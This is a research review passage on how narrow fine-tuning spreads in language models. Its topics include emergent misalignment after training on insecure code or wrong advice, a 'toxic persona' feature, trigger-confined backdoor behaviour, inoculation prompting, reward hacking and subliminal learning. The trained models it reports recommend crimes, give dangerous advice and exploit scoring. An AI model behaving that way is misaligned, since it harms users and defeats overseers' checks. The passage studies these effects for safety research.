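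Across these experiments, trained preferences spread most predictably when the training answers included reasons or a recognizable outlook, as the economics answers did. A list of favorite teams gives a model much less to generalize from, so general side effects of fine-tuning can outweigh the effect of the content. Explanations in documents can supply a reason, but a few conflicting examples may override it. Training two models on opposite preferences helps distinguish effects of the content from general side effects. The economics models moved in opposite directions, as the theory of a shared ideology predicts, while the sports models moved in the same direction.

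Even when a prediction succeeds, researchers can detect only the shifts they thought to test for. Graham and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which also applies to the experiments on cheese, sports and fruit. If the cheese chats had also made a model prefer mild flavors or soft textures, questions about art prices and trade policy would not have revealed it. The number of affected categories also depends on how researchers divide them. Splitting criminal justice into policing, prisons and sentencing could turn one shift into three, even if the model's answers stayed the same.

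## Experiments that train bad behavior in one domain

The experiments on cheese and sports teams looked for effects on related tastes and opinions, but in *emergent misalignment*, training on bad answers in one domain changes a model's answers on subjects with no obvious connection to it. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives the example of a model trained to give wrong advice about car maintenance, which told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank. No natural category of topics contains both car maintenance and bank robbery, so the behavior must have attached to something other than a topic.

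### The insecure-code experiment

Betley, Tan and colleagues report in *Emergent Misalignment* that they discovered the effect by accident. They were studying whether models can describe their own behavior and had fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. When they asked the model if it was aligned with human values, it answered "No".

The training data consisted of 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. One answer copies a file and then lets anyone on the computer change it. The researchers removed all comments and filtered out any mention of security, so the model could not pick up on words like "exploit". They then asked the trained model eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and 48 more that they had registered in advance. A second model scored each answer for alignment and coherence.

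The rate of misaligned answers varies widely between models. *Nature* published a version of the study in 2026, *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, along with the referees' reports. One referee pointed out that on the 48 registered questions, every model except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 3% of the time or less. The researchers replied with much higher rates for GPT-4.1 and cited a follow-up study in which that model gave misaligned answers 48% of the time after training on insecure code.

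They also ran several controls to find out which feature of the data mattered.

| Training data | Broad misalignment? |
|---|---|
| Insecure code in reply to ordinary requests | Yes |
| The same code, in reply to users who asked for insecure code | No |
| Answers that comply with harmful requests | No, the model behaved very differently |
| Number sequences with negative associations, such as hate symbols | Yes |
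| Ordinary number sequences | No |

The same referee thought the effect unsurprising, because earlier work had found a single internal direction that controls whether language models refuse requests, and training on bad code might weaken refusals. The control with harmful requests is good evidence against this explanation. A model that no longer refuses will help a user who asks for something harmful, but the insecure-code model volunteers harmful answers to innocent questions.

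Marks and colleagues take the control with requested code as support for their persona account. The referee suggested that the innocent context in those prompts might just be a strong cue for normal behavior. The control can't distinguish between these explanations, because every prompt that gives the user an innocent motive also contains words that could act as that cue.

Betley and colleagues later showed that the model's role in the conversation also matters. They used a pretrained model that had not been trained to chat. When the format labeled the model's side of the conversation "Assistant", 58% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 3% after training on secure code. When the label was "User_2", the rates were 6% and 2%. This fits the idea that the behavior attaches to the Assistant character more than to code.

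### Bad advice in other domains

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether the effect was specific to code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law, personal finance and math, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers to each. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on wrong answers in any area, but not after training on correct ones. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones. Part of that difference may come from the scoring, since models trained on obviously wrong answers more often gave absurd replies, which the grader classed as incoherent.

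By their strict definition, an answer was misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. However, 23% of their 44 test prompts concerned health, so the score of a model trained on bad health advice partly reflects its behavior in the domain it was trained on. The models trained on math or car maintenance don't have this problem.

Reinforcement learning also produced the effect. When a grader rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, the model became misaligned outside the training domain. A reward is a number, so it carries much less information about how a malicious character would talk than a written example does. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training strengthened a representation the model already had.

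Most of these datasets are synthetic, and results with human writing are less clear. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) used answers to chemistry questions collected from an online forum. Training on the answers with the most downvotes caused broad misalignment, and training on those with the most upvotes caused less, but still some. Some of the effect may therefore be general drift away from the model's earlier safety training. Wang and colleagues found that human-written data caused broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

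### Why training finds the general solution

Training examples of bad medical advice fit both the rule "give bad medical advice" and the rule "behave badly". To find out why models tend to learn the broader rule, researchers first had to produce a model that had learned only the medical one. Ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 such examples did not achieve this. The resulting model gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions, but it also gave misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

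Mixing good advice from other domains into the training data did not confine the bad behavior to medical advice. When one in every six examples was bad, the model still became broadly misaligned. With one part bad advice to 12 parts good, the general misalignment disappeared, but the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. Both families of theory predict that such contrast examples should narrow a behavior, but here they mostly weakened it.

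The researchers succeeded by adding a penalty for changing the model's behavior outside medicine:

loss = error on bad medical advice + λ × KL divergence on other domains

*KL divergence* measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, in this case the fine-tuned model's and the original model's probabilities for each next token. It is zero when the two sets are identical. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. For the other domains, GPT-4o rewrote each medical question and its good and bad answers as a closely matching example about a subject such as finance.

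With a strong penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but no misaligned answers to the general questions. With a weaker penalty, it sometimes gave no misaligned answers to those questions either, but misalignment appeared when the researchers scaled up the weight changes, because the model had learned the general solution too weakly to affect its answers. The strong penalty's success agrees with Kaplan and colleagues' finding that penalizing changes in outputs protects old facts better than penalizing changes in weights.

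The researchers then compared the narrow and general solutions in three forms: a single steering vector, a rank-1 LoRA adapter and a rank-32 LoRA adapter. To compare efficiency, they scaled each solution up and down and measured its error on the medical training data. The general solution reached a lower error with smaller weight changes, and it still had the lower error when they scaled each solution to its best size.

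For *stability*, they added random noise to each solution x:

x′ = √(1 − ε²) × x + ε × y

Here x is the original solution, y is noise at right angles to it, and ε is the noise level. If y is as long as x, x′ has the same length. With ε at 0.6, x′ is 0.8x + 0.6y. At every noise level, the narrow solution's error rose more than the general solution's. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow solution turned back into the general one.

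The general solution does better even on medical questions, which is surprising because both rules call for bad advice there. One hypothesis is that the narrow model sometimes fails to treat a question as medical, and that training penalizes these failures heavily. The error on an example is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the training answer. Suppose the general model always gives the training answer a probability of 0.9, for an average error of 0.11. Suppose the narrow model gives it 0.95 on 95 questions out of 100 and 0.01 on the other five. Its average probability is about the same, but its average error is 0.28. The researchers have not confirmed this hypothesis, and language models are usually good at recognizing medical questions.

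Repeating a few examples sometimes had the opposite effect. When the researchers trained a rank-1 adapter many times on about four different examples, it stayed narrow but gave much less bad advice. With five examples, it sometimes became broadly misaligned. This is some evidence against the size principle, which predicts that more examples from one domain should make the model's behavior narrower.

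The efficiency result fits the gradient account better. In the linear coffee-maker example, gradient descent finds the smallest weights that fit the data, and here the smaller solution is the general one. This explains only why training would use a general direction that is already available, not why one direction covers bad medical advice, crime and contempt for humanity. The researchers acknowledge this limitation.

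The spread from one kind of harm to another most likely comes from pretraining text, where people who do only one kind of harm are rare, so a model can predict text better by representing a generally bad character. In the networks that Saxe and colleagues studied, properties that occur together form strong patterns, which the networks learn early. A direct test would be to pretrain small models on text in which different characters commit different kinds of harm, then check whether training them on one kind still leads them to commit others.

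### A feature for bad characters

OpenAI's researchers found a direction that fits this explanation. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the activity. They trained the autoencoder on GPT-4o's activity as it processed pretraining text, so the features predate the fine-tuning.

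Wang and colleagues first measured which of the 2.1 million features became more active on the test prompts after training on wrong answers. They then used the direction of each of the 1,000 features with the largest increases as a steering vector. Ten of these features strongly increased misalignment in the original GPT-4o and strongly reduced it in the fine-tuned models. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, including a war criminal and a fictional villain.

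Steering is a causal test because it changes only the feature, not the weights. Adding the direction to the original GPT-4o made it give misaligned answers without any fine-tuning. Subtracting it almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but was less effective in the model trained on bad legal advice. The feature therefore accounts for much of the effect but probably not all of it. Steering strongly enough to cause misalignment also made some answers incoherent.

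The persona feature helps answer the objection about one direction covering many harms, since a villain's lines can include any of those harms. It also fits the finding that a single constant vector can produce a trained behavior. But the features were selected for their effect on a broad set of harmful answers, so the search would probably have missed a feature specific to bad legal advice.

The effect also seemed easy to reverse. OpenAI reports that 120 examples of secure code reduced the insecure-code model's rate of misaligned answers to zero. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a small number of good examples also appeared to remove misalignment almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. With the lengths matched, models could become misaligned and realigned repeatedly. The paper concludes that the effect is more brittle than earlier studies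 imply. Models that give no misaligned answers to standard questions can also still give them in other formats, as Dubiński and colleagues found with answers written as Python strings.

### Removing a concept during training

If training relies on an existing direction, blocking that direction should make the model learn something else. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* tests this. Its authors fine-tune a model on insecure code and look for the main directions in which its activity has changed. They examine the texts that activate each direction and pick out those related to crime, violence or secrets. Then they train the original model again, removing these directions from its activity at each step. For a direction v of length 1, this changes the activity h to

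h′ = h − (h · v) × v

The training data stay the same, and the finished model runs normally, with nothing removed.

The method reduced misaligned answers by a factor of 18 in a Qwen model and 6 in a Mistral model, and both still learned to write insecure code. Weaker learning does not explain the result, because models trained on fewer examples were much more misaligned than the Qwen model at the same level of insecure coding. Removing the directions the researchers had chosen also reduced misalignment more than removing random directions or those that had changed most.

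Another experiment tested the method on training data that fit two rules equally well. Each prompt contained two multiple-choice questions on different subjects, such as sports and grammar, and the model had to answer only one. In training, both questions had the same correct letter, so the data did not determine which one to answer. Ordinary fine-tuning usually led the model to learn the wrong rule. Using the method to remove features for the unwanted subject raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% in some cases.

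A trainer could apply the same idea to Tarrow by removing a direction for coffee makers in general and checking whether hostility still spreads to Osterby. This would require no contrast examples, but the direction would have to represent coffee makers and not Tarrow. The method failed on a task that required distinguishing a question about subject-verb agreement from one about pronouns, and the researchers found it difficult to isolate features for such closely related concepts. Even when the method works, it blocks only one generalization, and the model may learn another unwanted one.

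### Predicting the rate in one domain from the rate in another

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) measured how the spread of a trained behavior to other domains depends on how strongly the model learned it. They trained five models on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, then counted unsafe answers in that domain and in others, such as cooking and do-it-yourself repairs. They varied the learning rate, the amount of data and other settings so that the models learned the behavior to different degrees.

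The two rates fell close to a straight line after a *probit* transformation:

Φ⁻¹(rate outside the domain) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate inside the domain)

Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point z standard deviations above the mean, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share back to z. It converts a rate of 50% to 0, because half the distribution lies below the mean. The intercept α and the slope β are estimated from the data.

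Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 216 of 256 medical questions. Mukherjee and colleagues add 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total, so that rates of 0% and 100% do not become infinite when transformed. The adjusted rate is 216.5 ÷ 257 = 0.842. About 84% of a normal distribution lies below one standard deviation above the mean, so the transformed rate is 1.0. With an invented intercept of −0.5 and a slope of 0.63, the transformed rate for repairs is −0.5 + 0.63 × 1.0 = 0.13, which corresponds to 55% unsafe answers.

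The slope β is a spillover ratio on the probit scale. If training raises the transformed rate for medicine by 1, it raises the transformed rate for repairs by β. A single value of β can therefore describe spread in both weakly and strongly trained models, while an ordinary ratio of percentages may not.

For medical advice and repairs, one line fitted to models from all the families accounted for 97% of the variation in the transformed rates for repairs (R² = 0.97). This close fit is partly unsurprising, because the learning rates ranged from far too low to very high, and any two behaviors that both increase with training will be closely related across such a range.

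Predicting results for a model left out of the fit is harder. For such models, the median R² was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for *sycophancy*, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both. In 7 of 50 tests on unsafe advice, the line predicted less accurately than the left-out model's average would have. OLMo 3 was one exception, because its slope from extreme sports to medicine was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the others.

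Weight decay, which keeps weights small, and LoRA adapter rank barely changed the slope. They reduced spread mainly by weakening the trained behavior itself. Many fine-tuning studies report only how often the behavior appears outside the domain, and that rate could be low just because the method taught the model less.

The slope from medicine to repairs was 0.63 when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. The table shows the difference this would make if the intercept were −0.5 in both cases.

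| Unsafe medical answers | Unsafe repair answers, slope 0.63 | Unsafe repair answers, slope 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 13% | 19% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 84% | 55% | 45% |
| 98% | 78% | 59% |

Real intercepts can differ, so Mukherjee and colleagues also compared pairs of models that gave unsafe answers at nearly equal rates inside the training domain. Across all pairs, training the last layers lowered the rate in other domains by a median of only 2 percentage points. The median reduction was 28 points among pairs in which both models gave unsafe answers at least half the time inside the training domain. Training later layers seems to help mainly when the model has learned the behavior well.

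The reason is unclear. Steering did not show the same decline in slope with depth, as it might have if late layers lacked a general direction for unsafe advice. However, its effect was strongest in the middle layers.

Sycophancy was about as frequent in the untrained domain as in the trained one, whichever layers the researchers trained, so the spillover ratio was close to 1. For example, a model that flattered users on legal questions did so about equally often on financial ones. The format of the data may contribute to this. In the published training examples for both law and medicine, users give their name and state a mistaken belief. If the test questions have the same form, the model could respond to that form and ignore the subject.

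The results for unsafe advice also depend on what counts as bad. Mukherjee and colleagues' judge classed 25% of a large sample of answers as unsafe, but only 4% of the same answers counted as misaligned under the scoring rules from the insecure-code study. Most of what spread from medicine to repairs was therefore dangerous advice without open malice. This is a narrower generalization than from insecure code to praise for AI rule, because medical and repair advice both belong to the ordinary category of practical advice. The relation was still close to linear under the stricter rules.

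### Uneven effects across questions and checkpoints

An average rate can make emergent misalignment look more uniform than it is. Zhang and colleagues trained a Qwen coding model on insecure code and scored its answers from 0 (totally harmful) to 100 (harmless). The table gives average scores for some of the standard questions.

| Subject of the question | Before training | After training | After training, answer in JSON format |
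|---|---|---|---|
| Granting the model one wish | 100 | 78 | 92 |
| Making money quickly | 97 | 80 | 97 |
| Boredom | 100 | 83 | 100 |
| Being fed up with one's husband | 99 | 94 | 98 |
| Guests for a dinner party | 100 | 99 | 98 |
| Gender roles | 100 | 99 | 100 |

The bad behavior spread to questions about wishes and boredom but hardly affected those about dinner guests. Asking for the answer in JSON, a data format common in programming, removed most of the effect. If the model had simply become a bad character, that character's behavior would have to depend considerably on the question and the answer format.

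Zhang and colleagues partly predicted these differences before fine-tuning. They used larger sets of questions and recorded the original model's activity as it read each one. A simple statistical model based on this activity explained about 20% to 50% of the variation in scores after fine-tuning. However, some questions invite harmful answers more than others, regardless of the training. The statistical model may have learned to recognize such questions, in which case its accuracy would be only weak evidence of how behavior spreads from a particular training set.

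Another of their results bears more directly on the gradient account. The more a test question's internal activity overlapped with that of the training questions, the more closely the change in its activity resembled the change in theirs. In one middle layer, overlap accounted for 84% of the variation in this resemblance, compared with 3% for overlap with random directions. In the last layer, it accounted for only 26%. Because the measure concerns internal activity, a test question's activity could shift in the same way without the model giving a harmful answer.

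The effect also depends on how far pretraining has progressed when the model is fine-tuned. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, applied the same insecure-code training to a series of *checkpoints*, copies of OLMo 3 saved at different points in pretraining. They measured how much probability the model assigned to misaligned answers in multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning made some checkpoints more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction of the effect changed repeatedly over the course of pretraining.

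Wen and colleagues suggest, but have not shown directly, that the representations connecting insecure code with other bad behavior may break down and recover during pretraining. Like the small models that Yang and Park fine-tuned on city angles, these checkpoints generalized differently from identical data, even though their general abilities were stable. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a general solution is always the easiest one to learn.

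### From domains to named entities

None of these training sets is about a single named entity. The insecure-code examples cover thousands of programming tasks, and the medical examples cover many illnesses and treatments. Because no name appears in every example, these studies cannot show whether a model would limit bad behavior to one entity if the data allowed it. The 500 questions about Tarrow do allow it, because each one contains the brand's name. The closest equivalent in these studies is a version in which misalignment appears only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase.

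The answers also imply different things about who gave them. Someone who knowingly gives dangerous medical advice is probably a bad person, but someone who dislikes a coffee maker may be decent. Unkind reviews of Tarrow may therefore do little to strengthen a toxic persona, even if the hostility spreads to Osterby. Conversely, a model might recommend crimes while still treating rival brands fairly.

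To separate the effect of naming one drug from the effect of harmful content, a trainer could train one model on 6,000 dangerous answers about ibuprofen and a second on equally dangerous answers about 200 different medicines. Both models would then answer questions about ibuprofen, other painkillers, other drugs, home repairs and ruling the world. A third model, trained on harmless complaints about ibuprofen, would show how much of the spread to other topics requires dangerous content. The probit results suggest comparing the first two models when they give dangerous answers about ibuprofen equally often. Otherwise, a model that had merely learned less could appear to have learned a narrower rule.

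## Experiments with triggers and system prompts

Researchers who study triggers pair every training example of a behavior with a fixed cue (a phrase, tag or system prompt), much as every question about Tarrow contains the brand's name. They then test the model with the cue, without it and with altered versions of it. The behavior may depend on the cue's exact wording, on something broader such as its meaning, or not on the cue at all, in which case it appears whether or not the cue is present.

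### Harmful advice behind a formatting instruction

Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned three models on harmful medical advice, with no good advice in the data. Every user message in the training data ended with an instruction to respond only between a start tag and an end tag, and every answer followed it. Saxena then asked each model the eight standard questions from the insecure-code study, 50 times each. The table shows how often the answers were misaligned.

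| Model | With the instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.0% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12.2% | 1.0% |

Adding examples of good medical advice without the instruction hardly changed these results. The rates were then 11.8% to 21.8% with the instruction and 0.2% to 0.5% without it. Saxena concludes that a model can confine misalignment to a cue without contrast examples, which is what the size principle predicts.

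Misalignment was less confined to the instruction for other kinds of advice, especially financial advice. Models trained on risky financial advice gave misaligned answers 21% to 40% of the time with the instruction and 6% to 16% without it. Models trained on dangerous sports advice did so 9% to 26% of the time with the instruction and 1% to 3% without it. Saxena suggests that ideas such as risk and return are part of so much general knowledge that a model has trouble isolating bad financial advice.

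A simpler explanation may be that much of the leak is ordinary bad financial advice. One of the eight standard questions is how to make money quickly, and if every answer to it were harmful, that question alone could produce a rate of 12.5%. Separate results for each question would show whether this is the case.

### Wording, meaning and form

To find out what the models were responding to, Saxena reworded the instruction for Qwen. In this test, 21.8% of the model's answers were misaligned with the original wording, compared with 11.2% when it was told to wrap its entire response between the tags and 10.0% when it was just told to use the tags. Another Qwen model learned to misbehave when told to start its response with "it looks like a duck".

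| Phrase in the test prompt | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| "it looks like a duck" (used in training) | 17.5% |
| "it quacks like a duck" | 23.8% |
| "it walks like a duck" | 17.5% |
| "it's probably a duck" | 15.0% |

These results rule out a dependence on the exact sentence. Saxena also takes them as strong evidence that the models learned the cue's meaning, but both reworded instructions still name the tags and all four phrases contain the word "duck", so a model that had learned only those words would also pass. Asking for square brackets, or for an answer that starts with "it looks like a goose", would be a better test. The differences between the duck phrases are also too small to interpret. All four rates are consistent with 80 answers per phrase, in which case the count for "quacks" was only five answers higher than for "looks".

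Dubiński and colleagues found that the form of a cue sometimes mattered more than its meaning. They studied *inoculation prompting*, which trains a model on bad behavior under a system prompt that requests it, so that the model associates the behavior with the request. Their models behaved well on standard tests but became misaligned under system prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt, including some with the opposite meaning.

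They also retested the control in which users asked for insecure code for educational purposes. After this training, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers when the test prompt stated such a purpose. The control is therefore weaker evidence for the persona account than it first appeared, because the training had caused some misalignment that the standard questions, which stated no such purpose, did not elicit.

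In another of their experiments, the cue was a topic. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to a fishing trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned, and when they asked about making quick money in the maritime industry, 4.3% were.

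These rates are low, but the behavior had clearly spread from fish recipes to a loose category of things connected with the sea. The contrast examples can explain why it spread this way. They were all recipes, so they taught the model not to apply the behavior to other food, but nothing in the training data distinguished fish from boats.

A behavior trained on one cue does not always extend to other cues in the same category. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) found that some triggers bind to a particular token and have little effect when another member of its category replaces it. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) found that a model trained on varied cues responded to unseen cues of the same kind far more often than one trained on a narrow set, but the varied set also contained more data.

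### When clean examples strengthen a behavior

Contrast examples usually narrow or weaken a behavior, but Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that such examples can also produce one. In their main experiment, a copy of Qwen3-8B instructed to answer in German wrote lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model can pick up a trait from another model's unrelated output if both started from the same weights, an effect called *subliminal learning*.

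A second copy of Qwen3-8B, trained on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. The resulting model answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael and never when it mentioned someone else or nobody. Training for as long on Michael's lists alone still produced no German, so the extra training steps do not explain the change. Even training on 20 times as many of Michael's lists produced German in at most 4% of answers.

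The effect also occurs without subliminal learning. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which Michael asked for the name of a bird and got an obsolete 19th-century one. The model then answered unrelated questions from Michael in a 19th-century manner 8.1% of the time. The rate rose to 71.9% when the data also included 20,000 requests from other users, answered with names still in use.

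The increase was smaller for misalignment. The bad examples showed *reward hacking*, exploiting the way a task is scored instead of doing it properly, and each came with an inoculation prompt. After training on 970 of them, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers under that prompt 6.7% of the time, up from 4.3% before training. The researchers then replaced 80% of the examples with the original model's own answers to similar tasks under a normal assistant prompt. The rate under the inoculation prompt rose to 15.7%, although the model had seen only a fifth as many bad examples. Under the normal prompt, the rate was 4.5%.

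Those figures use the highest rate each run reached during training, so they may be somewhat inflated, but the same procedure applied to both versions. A system prompt that resembled the inoculation prompt but didn't describe reward hacking also had some effect. The rate with that prompt was 9.5%, compared with 5.0% in the untrained model, so the behavior had attached to a range of similar prompts.

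The clean examples had to resemble the bad ones for the effect to appear. When the researchers used general instructions instead of similar tasks, the rate under the inoculation prompt was 9.7%, and with math problems it was 6.0%, no higher than with no clean data. In the German experiment, general instructions alone produced no German. Removing the names from every prompt also eliminated the effect, even in settings where the rate had been above 90%.

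Clarke and colleagues also examined the internals of two of the German models. The model trained only on Michael's lists had shifted slightly toward German for every name, and somewhat more for Michael, but the shift never showed in its answers. In the model trained on both kinds of list, the shift for Michael was six times as large, and other names produced almost none. Training on Michael's lists alone had apparently taught the first model a slight general lean toward German, which adding the clean lists turned into a strong response to his name.

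### A regression model of contrast

The researchers explain the effect with a regression that has two features, the training task and the trigger. Let b_task be the part of the trait that the model attributes to the task, such as continuing a list of numbers, and b_trig the part that it attributes to the trigger, such as the name Michael. Training makes the two add up to roughly the full trait on the bad examples, while keeping this penalty small:

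penalty = a × b_task² + c × b_trig²

A name is a much weaker feature than a whole task, so the weights must change more for the name to produce the same response. This makes c much larger than a. The researchers illustrate this with a = 50 and c = 1,500. If the task and the trigger always occur together, the solution that requires the least weight change attributes 30 times more of the trait to the task than to the trigger. An ordinary chat prompt that mentions Michael contains the trigger but not the task, so the trait barely appears.

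Clean examples contain the task without the trait, which makes it costly to attribute the trait to the task. The fraction L of the trait that the model attributes to the trigger is then

L = 1 ÷ (1 + c ÷ n_p + c ÷ (a + q × n_c))

where n_p is the number of bad examples, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the bad one, from 0 to 1. With 5,000 examples of each kind and identical tasks, the two fractions in the denominator are 1,500 ÷ 5,000 = 0.30 and 1,500 ÷ 5,050 = 0.30, so L is 1 ÷ 1.60 = 0.63. The table gives L for other amounts of clean data, again with 5,000 bad examples.

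| Clean examples | Same task (q = 1) | Loosely similar task (q = 0.1) | Unrelated data (q = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.03 |

The model also predicts that, for a fixed total number of examples, L is highest when the bad examples make up a fraction √q ÷ (1 + √q) of the data, which is never more than half. With 30,000 lists in total, the rate of German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were Michael's and was zero at both extremes. A peak at 30% implies a q of about 0.18, which is surprisingly low for lists in the same format, but the peak's position varied across repeats of the experiment.

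Some results do not fit the regression. It predicts that bad examples alone are never enough, yet Gemma 3 4B learned to answer Michael in German from 50,000 of his lists with no clean data. The regression also omits the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, but the choice of optimizer mattered. Gemma never learned the German trait with plain gradient descent.

A request for a wedding gift list that includes a Tarrow mentions the brand but doesn't involve the training task of reviewing a product. If the explanation is broadly right, training on fair-minded reviews of Osterby could therefore protect Osterby but make the model *more* hostile to Tarrow in the gift list. The linear coffee-maker example doesn't show this effect because it has no feature for the task.

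### Whether a model needs contrast examples

Saxena's models confined a behavior to a cue without contrast examples, while those of Clarke and colleagues needed such examples to learn a behavior. Differences in the bad data explain part of this conflict. Saxena used harmful medical advice, which makes a model misaligned by itself, and tested whether the misalignment would appear only with the cue. Clarke and colleagues were testing whether the trait would appear at all, because a few thousand lists of numbers have almost no effect by themselves. When they used risky financial advice as the bad data, they found no homeopathic learning, since the advice alone was enough to cause misalignment.

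The studies' results still conflict on whether misalignment stays confined to prompts with the cue. Zhao and colleagues also trained models on risky financial advice with a cue and no contrast examples, and found that much of the misalignment spread to prompts without the cue. The table lists the results for financial advice without contrast examples.

| Study | Model | Cue | Misaligned with the cue | Misaligned without it |
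|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saxena | Qwen 2.5 14B | Instruction to use tags | 40.0% | 16.3% |
| Saxena | Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction to use tags | 21.3% | 13.8% |
| Saxena | Gemma 3 12B | Instruction to use tags | 32.5% | 6.3% |
| Clarke and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Prompt describing an evil assistant | 53.4% | 11.3% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Random code | 60.7% | 49.3% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Session number | 57.1% | 48.8% |
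| Zhao and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Future date | 60.8% | 40.3% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Unusual persona | 67.0% | 27.7% |

The subject of the training data explains much of the difference in results. On Llama 3.1 8B, the one model that two of the studies share, the rate without the cue was 65% of the rate with it in Saxena's study and 41% to 85% in that of Zhao and colleagues. The two studies therefore roughly agree that, for this model and this subject, the behavior leaks after contrast-free training. The near-perfect confinement was found mostly with medical advice.

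The cue's meaning may also affect how well misalignment stays confined to prompts that contain the cue. A prompt describing an evil assistant makes bad advice unsurprising, and it confined the misalignment much better than a random code, which gives the model no reason for bad advice. But an instruction to use tags gives no reason either, and it confined bad medical advice almost completely.

Training settings can also determine the outcome. The evil-assistant prompt confined the misalignment only at the lower of two learning rates that Clarke and colleagues tried. Weak learning does not explain this, because models trained without the prompt reached almost the same misalignment rate, 54.0%. When the researchers mixed in 15 paraphrases of the prompt, the misalignment rate without the prompt rose from 11.3% to 24.2%, so a cue with fixed wording seems to confine a behavior better.

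A small extension of the regression can produce all three outcomes. Financial advice has something in common with ordinary chat, since both involve answering a person's question in prose, but number lists have almost nothing in common with it. If a test question contains half of the task feature, the response without the trigger is half of b_task, and the trigger adds b_trig.

| Training data | Response with the trigger | Response without it |
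|---|---|---|
| 5,000 bad examples | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| The same, plus 5,000 clean examples | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| 5,000 bad examples with a strong trigger (a = 1,500, c = 50) | 0.97 | 0.02 |

The top row resembles the leaks that Zhao and colleagues found with a random code. If the test question had contained none of the task feature, the same training would have seemed to teach the model nothing, as it did with the number lists. The middle row matches the result when Clarke and colleagues added 30,000 ordinary instructions to the financial advice. With an arbitrary tag as the trigger, misalignment was then at least 38.7% with the tag and at most 3.6% without it.

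The bottom row would fit Saxena's medical results if the instruction to use tags is a strong feature. This is plausible because the instruction changed the format of every answer as well as the prompt, but nobody has tested it. A trainer could keep the instruction in the prompts and remove the tags from the training answers. If misalignment then appeared on prompts without the instruction, the tags in the answers had done much to prevent that spread.

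### When a change of format looks like narrowness

Without Saxena's instruction, the prompt lacks the cue and the answer lacks the tag that opened every answer in training. A low rate of misbehavior in this test could therefore mean that the model has learned a rule about when to misbehave, or only that the test is unlike the training data.

The same problem can arise without a deliberate trigger, because any constant feature of the training prompts can become a cue, including a default system prompt. Switching from one ordinary system prompt to another between training and testing can lower the measured rate of emergent misalignment. An intervention that adds a prompt during training may therefore seem to stop a behavior from spreading when it has only made the test less like the training data.

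Irrelevant prompts are a useful control. If training under a fact about the planet Venus reduces misalignment as much as training under a carefully designed prompt, the design contributes little. In their experiments with financial advice, Clarke and colleagues gave every example a system prompt, with or without a trigger, so their comparisons varied the prompt's content but not whether a prompt was present.

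### Distance from the default persona

System prompts differ in how well they confine a behavior, and Zhao and colleagues tried to predict these differences before training. They trained 120 versions of Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B and measured narrowness, the gap between a behavior's rate under its training prompt and its average rate under other prompts. In a separate set of runs, Qwen learned to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". It mentioned them in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under the others, a narrowness of 16.6 percentage points. For reward hacking the rates were 69.0% and 69.5%, so the training prompt made no difference. Narrowness is also near zero when a model has barely learned a behavior, so it is hard to interpret without the two rates.

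Zhao and colleagues propose that a model's *default persona*, the character it shows with no system prompt, also influences its behavior under every other prompt. In their account, training under a prompt that evokes a similar character changes this shared influence, so the trained behavior spreads to other prompts. If the prompt evokes a very different character, training mostly changes what is specific to that prompt.

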